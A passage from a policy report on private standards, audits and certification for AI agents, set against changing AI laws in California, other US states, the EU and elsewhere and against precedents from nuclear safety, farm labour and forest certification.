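The law expressly allows developers and deployers to operate in California without hiring a verification organization or undergoing an audit. It also does not make anyone liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

AB 1405 has more force, but it applies to auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors may not assess their own work or a company in which they have a financial interest. They must tell the client what they could not examine, and keep the evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the state attorney general. The legislature relaxed a rule in an earlier version that barred auditors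 from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Both laws define a covered AI audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A private standard for agents' behaviour might go beyond California law. Certifying compliance with such a standard seems to fall outside the definition, so an unregistered certifier could go on selling those certificates. The scope of a covered audit also depends on California's other statutes, so if the legislature repealed a safety duty, auditors would no longer have to check it.

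The liability shield did not survive. SB 813 changed repeatedly between its first draft and the governor's signature:

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
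| July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new standards commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, with no commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The 2025 draft went further than Ball's proposal by protecting deployers as well as developers and covering ordinary negligence as well as misuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee's analyst also warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers, whose worst penalty would be losing their designation.

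Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of a handful of bodies qualified to become a certifier. The draft bill would have created a market that Fathom hoped to enter. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework. Neither Fathom's interest nor Ball's fellowship refutes the argument for licensing.

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill because its criteria were vague and it excluded industry from the certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, also opposed it. They objected to the legal shield because a company can already cite its compliance with a good standard in its defence. The signed law gives companies little more than this existing defence.

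By July 2026 the consumer lawyers were no longer among the registered opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists Fathom, the Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and several children's and privacy groups in support. TechNet still opposed the bill because it feared that US states would adopt conflicting rules, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted changes. Both had also signed a letter with other trade associations opposing AB 1405, in which they described the supply of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". That is a fair objection to compulsory audits in the near future, though a register with rules on independence is one way to build the supply.

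California has therefore created a way to recognise good auditors but given companies little new reason to hire them. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers. In Congress, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization twice a year. The bill is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model, but the organizations would check whether each developer complies with the statute and has an adequate safety framework of its own, rather than checking measured outcomes. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and provides for a study of licensing.

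### The nuclear industry's precedent

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the main American precedent for strict private rules with a public regulator behind them. Nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's inspectors, many on loan from other member companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the members' chief executives, so each knows which companies' plants got poor grades.

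An insurer and a regulator reinforce the peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can close a plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how these pressures worked at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO had found many of the faults early, but the company acted on them only when the regulator forced it to.

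American reactors became more reliable after INPO was created, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so the improvement is not a measure of what INPO achieved by itself.

AI companies share one of the conditions that made INPO possible. As Rees's title suggests, a meltdown at one plant could have turned the public against every nuclear operator, and a disaster caused by one AI company's agent might do the same to its rivals. But nuclear operators lost little by sharing their safety methods because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Nuclear operators also faced a regulator that could shut them down, and a government that is loosening its AI rules is unlikely to create a regulator with that power.

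### Contracts that workers can enforce

Worker-driven social responsibility does not need a willing regulator. Its supporters criticise corporate codes of conduct because the people a code should protect cannot enforce it when the brand writes the code, hires the auditor and decides what to do about violations. Under a worker-driven agreement, a worker organisation is a party to the contract and can take the company to arbitration or court for breaking its promises.

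The Fair Food Program, which began among tomato pickers in Florida, shows how a binding contract can enforce private rules. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' organisation, signed binding agreements with large buyers such as McDonald's. The buyers promised to buy only from farms that follow a code the workers helped write, and to pay about a penny more per pound, which reaches the pickers as a bonus. An independent council inspects the farms and runs a telephone line for complaints. If a farm does not correct a serious violation, the council suspends it and every participating buyer must stop ordering from it. The Bangladesh Accord adapted the binding agreement to factory safety.

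In theory, this addresses several weaknesses of voluntary codes. The buyer controls access to the market, so suspension costs the farm real money, and the higher price helps the farm afford compliance. Workers are present every day and can report what an annual inspector would miss. The buyer can't quietly abandon the agreement when public attention fades, because the other party can sue.

Such a contract is also less vulnerable to a race to the bottom than a licence. A government that repeals a safety rule does not normally cancel private contracts that impose the same duty. The parties can also choose arbitration abroad, since more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Enforcement still depends on the state, but it requires only working courts, not a strict AI regulator.

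The difficulty is getting a company to sign in the first place. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers boycotted Taco Bell for about four years before its parent company agreed to terms in 2005. Even a company that signs is bound only until the contract expires.

An equivalent contract for AI might commit travel agencies to use only AI agents that meet a safety standard, and to drop any developer that an independent monitor suspends. In the tomato trade, a few giant buyers have power over many farms that need their orders, but no single buyer has that much power over a model developer. The contract would have more effect on small agent builders, or on larger developers if very large customers signed it together. It would also need people to observe the agents daily, as the pickers do on farms. Employees who work alongside an agent could report its mistakes, though they might not see the harm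 it does to outsiders.

### How private standards affect what states do

Licences and contracts can also change what governments do next. In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan, Amanda Clarke and Benjamin Faveri describe three pathways, drawing on the history of private rules in other industries:

- **Oppose and fend off.** Companies create private standards to persuade a government that it need not legislate. The facial recognition companies that offered optional audits in place of a ban came close to this.
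- **Engage and push.** Private groups develop standards and press governments to adopt or rely on them. Whoever moves first may gain a lasting advantage, because later laws tend to build on standards that already exist.
- **Lead and inspire.** Campaigners or companies set a standard more ambitious than any government would yet accept, and try to change what people expect of the industry. Worker-driven agreements fit best here.

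Auld and colleagues judged that AI standards were mostly following the path of engaging and pushing. SB 813 has since taken that path, as California wrote into law a version of the private verification model that Fathom had promoted. But a standard can change paths, and if companies cite California's voluntary assessments as a reason to reject compulsory audits, the scheme will help them fend off regulation.

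Auld and colleagues also expected "focusing events", such as accidents and scandals, to disturb the pattern and produce new private standards. Accidents can also strengthen the state. The Three Mile Island accident led nuclear companies to found INPO and the government to tighten the public rules that gave INPO much of its power.

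## Are governments loosening the rules for AI agents?

Since the start of 2025, governments have loosened some AI rules and tightened others. In the United States, the White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI, while California, New York and Illinois have passed new laws on it. The European Union has postponed much of its AI Act but repealed little of it. Most of the loosening affects rules on particular uses of AI, which are the most likely to cover deployed agents, while most of the tightening affects the few companies that train the largest models.

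### The American attempt to override US state laws

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the Biden administration's order on AI. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes the old order as focused on harm and the new one as aimed at removing regulatory barriers to innovation. Both orders were instructions to federal agencies and did not change US state laws.

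A second order, signed on 11 December 2025, targeted those laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it required the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging US state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) pointed out that California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

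An executive order cannot repeal a US state's law. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but this normally requires Congress to pass a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on US state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The White House followed in March 2026 with its framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt US state law.

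By the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption statute, and no court had endorsed the administration's theory. But Colorado had already loosened its rules. Its 2024 Act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, since Polis had voiced doubts about the original Act when he signed it.

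Congress has moved towards narrower preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed to suspend US state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though it required audits of the leading developers. The same two representatives' FRONTIER Act would only stop US states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect rules for deployers and users. A US state could still make a travel agency cap what its AI booking agent spends, but could not order the model's developer to hire an auditor.

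Even that limit may not last. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which US state laws would survive if they protected people better than the federal law. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists that among the open questions for the new Congress.

### What the European Union postponed

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date. It postponed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

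The omnibus also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, although the European Commission can write AI requirements into the separate rules on machinery. The Commission can limit how far the Act applies to medical devices and other sectors where existing law already contains similar requirements.

The official justification was largely economic. When the Council, which represents the member countries, adopted the law, a Cypriot minister called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). There was also a practical reason for the delay. The European standards organisations had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. The Commission had first proposed that the countdown to compliance begin when the standards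 were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Part of the delay therefore came from slow private standard-setters and would have been hard to avoid even if Europe had not feared losing investment.

Some rules became stricter. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that this raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, and that the law did not roll back anything already in force. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, therefore remain.

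### Lighter rules in Britain and Australia

In January 2025 the British government removed the head of its competition agency, the CMA, for doing too little to support growth. In October the government proposed regulatory sandboxes for testing AI products. Yoo treats these steps as part of a shift from preventing harm to promoting productivity, which he also finds in the United States, the EU and Australia. But British companies are still responsible for their agents. The CMA told them in 2026 that they answer for an agent as they would for an employee.

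Australia has shelved a plan, proposed in September 2024, for mandatory "guardrails" on AI in high-risk settings. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, opposed the plan and later recommended that AI-specific regulation "should be a last resort". In December 2025 the government published a national plan that relied on existing law, and it has since said that it will not proceed with the guardrails "at this time". Vogel and Kagan had warned that governments might hold back from regulating in this way.

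### The US states that went the other way

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The Act defines "frontier" models, the most capable ones, by the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

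New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's December order. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul said it built on California's framework, so at least one US state followed California's stricter approach while the federal government was threatening to sue.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York rely mainly on developers' own reports. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the Illinois law specifies what access auditors get to the company, how long records must be kept and what must be published. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. California's SB 813 has a government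 agency draw up standards and procedures for verification organizations but does not require companies to hire one.

These laws have some support outside the groups that usually favour regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws' weakness is that each developer writes its own safety framework, so a company could commit to very little and still meet its commitments, as chemical firms could under Responsible Care. Publication makes a weak framework easier to criticise, and an audit can show whether the company follows it, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

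### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, which gives them new power over legislation, spending and investigations from January (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, perhaps with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, would need only four Republican votes.

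That is a forecast, and Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto any bill. Hashim thinks the defeat makes it more likely, but not certain, that Trump will sign. The elections have therefore made it less likely that a federal law will block stricter US state laws, but they have not yet changed any rule for AI agents.

Local votes had a more immediate effect. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. These results fit poorly with the race-to-the-bottom theory, which assumes that governments want the investment. Many voters evidently thought a data centre would do them more harm than good. But they objected to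 buildings, and refusing a data centre gives a town no control over agents that run on servers elsewhere.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is best understood as a private commitment that the government promoted. Officials brought the companies together and announced the terms, but the duties come from the companies' own promises.

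The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A safety team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
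| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no date for auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the audit could then take three years without breaching the commitments. The accord also does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs. Since the commitments are voluntary, a signatory that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, however, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might be sued.

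The accord could lead to binding rules or take their place. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. But according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the administration cites the accord as a reason to oppose a statute, the accord will have the effect the AI Now Institute fears from weak rules. For now, Illinois's audit requirement is the stronger of the two because a company cannot withdraw from it.

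### Which measures reach agents

Few of these measures were written with agents in mind. Whether a measure applies to an agent usually depends on who made the underlying model or what job the agent does.

| Measure | Who has duties | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, now postponed | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses | Will cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that books flights |
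| Colorado's replacement law | Companies whose AI helps make important decisions about people | Covers an agent used in hiring, mainly through notices |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Developers of the largest models | Cover the model inside an agent, mainly for catastrophic risks |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Covers their models, but puts no duties on other companies that build or deploy agents |

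California's law shows how much falls outside the frontier laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human supervision, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into an airline's database to find a cheaper seat would fall far below that threshold. The law also doesn't limit what an agent may spend or require it to identify itself to the websites it visits.

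The frontier laws and the accord have some indirect effect on agents. Most agents run on a few companies' models, so making one of those models safer could improve many agents at once. But a safer model could not make up for a confirmation step that an agent builder left out or a spending limit that a travel agency set carelessly.

In the EU, who supervises an AI system can also depend on who made its model. The omnibus clarified that the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. OpenAI's agent would normally come under the AI Office, while a start-up's agent built on the same OpenAI model would come under a national authority. If national authorities differ in strictness, the start-up may have some reason to choose its country carefully.

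### A race or a shared opinion?

Governments are racing to relax their rules if each does so because a rival has, and would have kept its rules if the rival had kept its own. But several governments may relax their rules at about the same time because they reached the same view separately or reacted to the same event, so the timing alone does not prove that they are racing.

The public record contains some signs of rivalry between governments. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the EU adopted as a blueprint, blamed regulation for Europe's poor productivity compared with America's and gave the AI Act as a main example. Australia's Productivity Commission observed that no other country seemed likely to follow that Act. But the EU and Australia also had weak productivity growth at home, which would have made lighter rules attractive anyway. In Washington, the change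 of president is enough to explain the January 2025 order. The outside pressure on Colorado came from the federal government and a company, not from another state competing with it for investment.

Economists test for a race by estimating how each government responds to its rivals:

strictness of a government's rules = *ρ* × average strictness of its rivals' rules + its own circumstances + events that affect everyone

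If *ρ* is zero, governments ignore each other. If it is positive, they move together, though they may only be learning from each other. They are more likely to be racing if they respond most to governments they compete with for investment, and less to those that merely share their politics. A race is also more likely if they respond more to laxer rivals than to stricter ones, because only a laxer rival threatens to take their investment.

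In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky applied this test to US states' enforcement of three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to those they competed with for investment. But they did not respond mainly to laxer competitors, as they would in a race to the bottom, and stricter competitors also had some influence.

Research on labour rules gives more support to the idea of a race. William Olney's *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013) found that developed countries that weakened laws protecting workers from dismissal attracted more investment from American multinationals, and that countries tended to weaken these laws when their competitors did. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), by Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, found that countries' labour standards also moved together, more strongly in enforcement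 than in the laws themselves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conclusion that races are rare may therefore understate how common they are in labour rules.

Cost may explain the difference. Wages and dismissal rules matter to almost every employer, while pollution control is a small expense for most firms. A published safety framework and a yearly audit are cheap for a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing, so they give it little reason to relocate. A rule that delayed the release of each new model by six months would cost far more, and governments would have more reason to fear that companies would leave.

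Nobody can yet apply Konisky's test to AI with much confidence, because most AI laws are less than three years old. The test would need a dated record of each government's rules and of where companies moved their staff, laboratories and spending after the rules changed. Davies and Vadlamannati's finding suggests that the record should also include inspections, fines and the number of enforcement staff for each law, because a government that wants to please investors can keep a strict AI law without staffing the agency responsible for it.

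## What forest certification changed and which forests it missed

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Leading environmental groups then turned to eco-labels, hoping these would achieve more, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). A coalition of these groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its certificates have reduced forest clearing in some places, but researchers have found little or no effect in others. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the founders were mainly worried about tropical forests.

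### How a forest earns a certificate

The FSC's members vote in three chambers. Conservation groups belong to the environmental chamber, unions and indigenous peoples' organisations to the social chamber, and timber companies and retailers to the economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Timber companies therefore cannot outvote the other two chambers, however many of them join. Mueller and Yoo proposed a similar safeguard for AI standards committees.

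The members' standard has ten principles and 57 criteria, according to Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* It prohibits turning natural forest into plantations, for example, and requires managers to protect threatened species. Other criteria cover working conditions and indigenous peoples' rights. A forest manager who wants a certificate goes through four steps:

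1. The manager hires and pays an independent certifier that has accreditation to apply FSC rules.
2. The certifier inspects the forest and lists what the manager must correct.
3. Once the forest meets the standard, the certifier issues a certificate for five years.
4. The certifier returns every year and can suspend or revoke the certificate if the manager does not fix new problems.

Sawmills and traders need a separate certificate, so that a shop can trace a labelled plank back to a certified forest.

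Certification can be expensive. In Peru, certified companies have to monitor their forests, hire consultants and put workers on a formal payroll with health benefits, which is uncommon in uncertified logging areas. In return, they may get a higher price for their timber or access to export markets that require proof it is legal.

Certifiers' correction requests give some idea of how much managers have to change. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reviews several studies of these requests. One study of more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forests found that most concerned minor procedural matters. Another, covering 129 forests in 21 countries, found that most required substantial changes on the ground. But a request shows only what the certifier asked for, and the manager might have made the change anyway.

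### Separating the certificate from the manager

If certified forests lose 0.5% of their trees a year and uncertified ones lose 1%, certification may have halved the loss, or the certified forests may already have been losing only 0.5% before they joined, in which case it changed nothing. The second explanation, a selection effect, did not make Responsible Care look better than it was, because that program attracted the dirtier firms. But it is likely in forestry, where a careful manager has little to change and so can get a certificate cheaply. In Mexico, early promoters of the FSC concentrated on forests that were already well managed.

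Researchers deal with this by matching. For each certified forest, they look for uncertified ones that resemble it in features that affect clearing, such as size, slope, distance from a city and local population. Many then compare how the two groups changed over time:

effect = (certified loss after − certified loss before) − (matched loss after − matched loss before)

If yearly loss falls from 0.8% to 0.6% in the certified forests and from 0.8% to 0.7% in the matched ones, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Comparing each forest with its own past removes the influence of anything permanent, such as poor soil. Subtracting the change in the matched forests removes the influence of events that affected both groups, such as a fall in the price of timber. The estimate can still be wrong if something else changed in the certified forests at the same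 time. For example, a new owner might apply for a certificate and also stop clearing land for unrelated reasons.

### What happened in certified forests

Mexico is a useful test of whether a private standard can make up for a weak state. Its environment ministry promoted FSC certification because it lacked the money and staff to enforce its own forest rules. Blackman and colleagues used satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to follow 3,010 forests, 64 of which were certified at some point. The certified forests were on average about six times as large as the others and had fewer people living nearby, so the researchers matched them with similar uncertified forests before comparing them. They found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation, and they reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2018.

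The certificates may still have had an effect. Forests in the sample lost only about 0.1% of their area a year, which makes a small change hard to detect. A rough calculation from the 2015 paper's margins of error suggests that certification could have reduced clearing by about a quarter without the researchers detecting it. Many certificates also lapsed. About 100 Mexican forests had obtained one since 1996, but only 48 were still certified when the paper appeared.

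The results from Indonesia were more encouraging. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) matched 67 villages on certified logging land in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with 33 on uncertified logging land. It compared how the pace of forest loss changed after certification, which most companies received in about 2006, and estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. Villages on certified land also became less likely to report air pollution and respiratory infections.

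However, the area of forest with gaps in it grew by about 4 square kilometres per village. The likely cause is selective logging, in which a company fells chosen trees and leaves the rest standing. This disturbs the forest but does less damage than clearing it. The estimate for deforestation is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten. The 67 villages were on land belonging to only four certified logging operations, so the result may partly reflect how those four were run.

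The best comparison of different private rules comes from Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations and three private schemes tried to stop them. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) compares matched properties under each scheme, using land-use maps from 1986, 2001 and 2011. Before 2001, owners in the study converted an average of 2.35% of their natural forest each year.

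| Scheme | Who made the rules | Effect on the yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | Companies together with environmental and social groups | Down 0.87 percentage points |
| Joint Solutions Project | Timber companies and environmental groups, after a campaign against the companies | Down 0.51 percentage points |
| CERTFOR | The forestry trade association and semi-official agencies | No significant reduction |

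The figures are for properties in one scheme only. Properties in several schemes did no better than those in the FSC alone. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that the FSC did best because companies and campaigners worked out its rules together, but they say that three schemes are too few to establish this.

All three schemes prohibited conversion, yet together they reduced it by only 2–23%. Part of the shortfall is because the later period began in 2001, before the schemes took effect. The schemes saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. The researchers also checked for displacement, in which the harmful activity moves to places the rules do not cover. Uncertified properties near participating ones lost forest no faster than those further away, but this test would not have detected clearing that moved to another region.

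In the Brazilian Amazon, the measured effect of certification depends on the method. In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) compared certified forest in the states of Pará and Rondônia with similar land that the law also set aside for sustainable logging. According to the FSC's own summary, they matched areas on features such as distance from roads, sawmills and cities. They found that certification made deforestation less likely between 2001 and 2019, though the result did not hold equally well in every region. Their 2018 study, which used a different method, found signs of increased tree loss in certified Brazilian forest. The newer study therefore supports only cautious optimism about certification in Brazil.

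Certification had little or no effect on forest loss in Peru and Cameroon. Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon*, studied 525 areas where the state had granted logging rights, 34 of which gained FSC certificates between 2006 and 2013. They estimated that certification reduced yearly forest loss by about 0.05 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Dröge and colleagues report that an earlier study in Peru found a reduction of 0.1% in one of three regions. In Cameroon, researchers found a reduction of 0.03% in one of four regions.

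These differences may depend on who clears the forest. In Chile, the companies that joined the schemes were clearing it themselves and could stop. In the Amazon, logging companies usually take selected trees, and much of the later clearing is done by farmers who arrive along the logging roads and aren't bound by the companies' certificates.

A company can still make it harder for outsiders to damage its forest. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* describes how certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers. Researchers in Gabon and the Republic of Congo found more large mammals, including forest elephants and gorillas, in certified forests than in non-certified ones. Certification can therefore change how a company behaves without measurably reducing forest loss.

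### The forests without certificates

In 2019 the FSC covered about 5% of the world's forest. Its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), covered 7.9%. Since 1.8% had both certificates, the two schemes together covered about 11%. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, so certified forest everywhere else makes up less than 2% of the world's forest.

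Certification was least common in the tropics, where forests were in most danger. Tropical countries tend to have weaker institutions, and certification there is expensive compared with what a forest manager can expect to gain. It also does little about farming, the main reason people clear tropical forest. Someone who burns a forest to graze cattle does not need a timber label, so the threat of losing one does not deter him.

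This helps explain why certification has made no visible difference to national rates of forest loss. Dröge and colleagues compared certification and forest loss in more than 113 countries, using certification data from 2005 to 2019 and controlling for factors such as income, population growth and corruption. Countries with more certified forest did not lose less forest, whether the certificates came from the FSC or PEFC. Two of the three statistical models linked more certification with slightly more loss. But certified forests are mostly working forests, and satellites record a harvest as loss even if the owner replants.

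A national comparison could easily miss a real benefit. If certificates cover 5% of a country's forest and reduce clearing there by a fifth, national clearing falls by only about 1%:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Dröge and colleagues acknowledge that national averages may hide local effects. They also note that countries with strong institutions may both protect their forests and attract certifiers, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They could not compare individual forests across the world because neither the FSC nor PEFC provided precise maps of the land it certifies.

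Two earlier international studies did link FSC certification to better-protected forests. Both relied on figures that governments report to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, which still counts land as forest after loggers have cut down every tree, as long as the land is due to remain in forest use. The satellite data are better evidence of whether trees are standing, although they cannot always distinguish a planned harvest from permanent destruction.

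Rigorous studies are also scarce for a scheme that has existed for more than 30 years. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025) searched for research in developing countries that could separate the effect of certification from other causes. Their review for the Green Climate Fund, *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, found only five such studies, one of them about coffee. The results were mixed, and the studies measured outcomes too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The five did not include the Chilean study or the 2024 research from Brazil, both of which found reductions, so the full record is somewhat more favorable to certification than the review suggests.

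Certifiers of AI agents could avoid this problem by publishing, from the start, which agents they certify and when. Researchers could then compare certified agents' incidents before and after certification with those of similar uncertified agents, if someone also recorded incidents involving the uncertified agents.

### Competition from an easier standard

A company that dislikes a strict private standard can help set up a more lenient one. The FSC's voting rules cannot prevent this form of capture, because the industry does not need to win a vote inside the FSC if it can offer buyers a different label. European associations of forest owners and forestry companies founded PEFC in 1999 as a more flexible alternative. PEFC lets each country's certification body write its own standard and endorses those that meet its general requirements. Many of its voting members have close ties to the industry,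 and its rules on auditors' independence are looser than the FSC's.

A lenient rival could weaken the strict standard by taking its members. If shops accept both labels, forest owners will choose the cheaper one, and the FSC must relax its rules or lose business. But the strict standard could also lead the lenient one to tighten its rules, if campaigners and buyers can tell the two apart and refuse the weaker label. PEFC's larger area shows that many forest owners preferred it or found it easier to join, but not that the FSC lowered its requirements to compete.

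In Chile, certification standards mostly became stricter. Outside reviewers initially criticised CERTFOR, the industry scheme that PEFC later endorsed, for protecting natural forests poorly, but its final plantation standard clearly restricted the conversion of natural forests. Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from the FSC may explain the change. The FSC remained stricter in one respect, since it would not certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994.

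Pressure from customers abroad helped keep the standards from falling. In 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy Chilean wood only if it was FSC-certified. Home Depot, a large American retailer, then brought campaigners together with Arauco and CMPC, Chile's two biggest forestry companies. In the 2003 Joint Solutions Project agreement, the companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land. They had supported CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, but after further criticism from campaigners they sought FSC certification as well.

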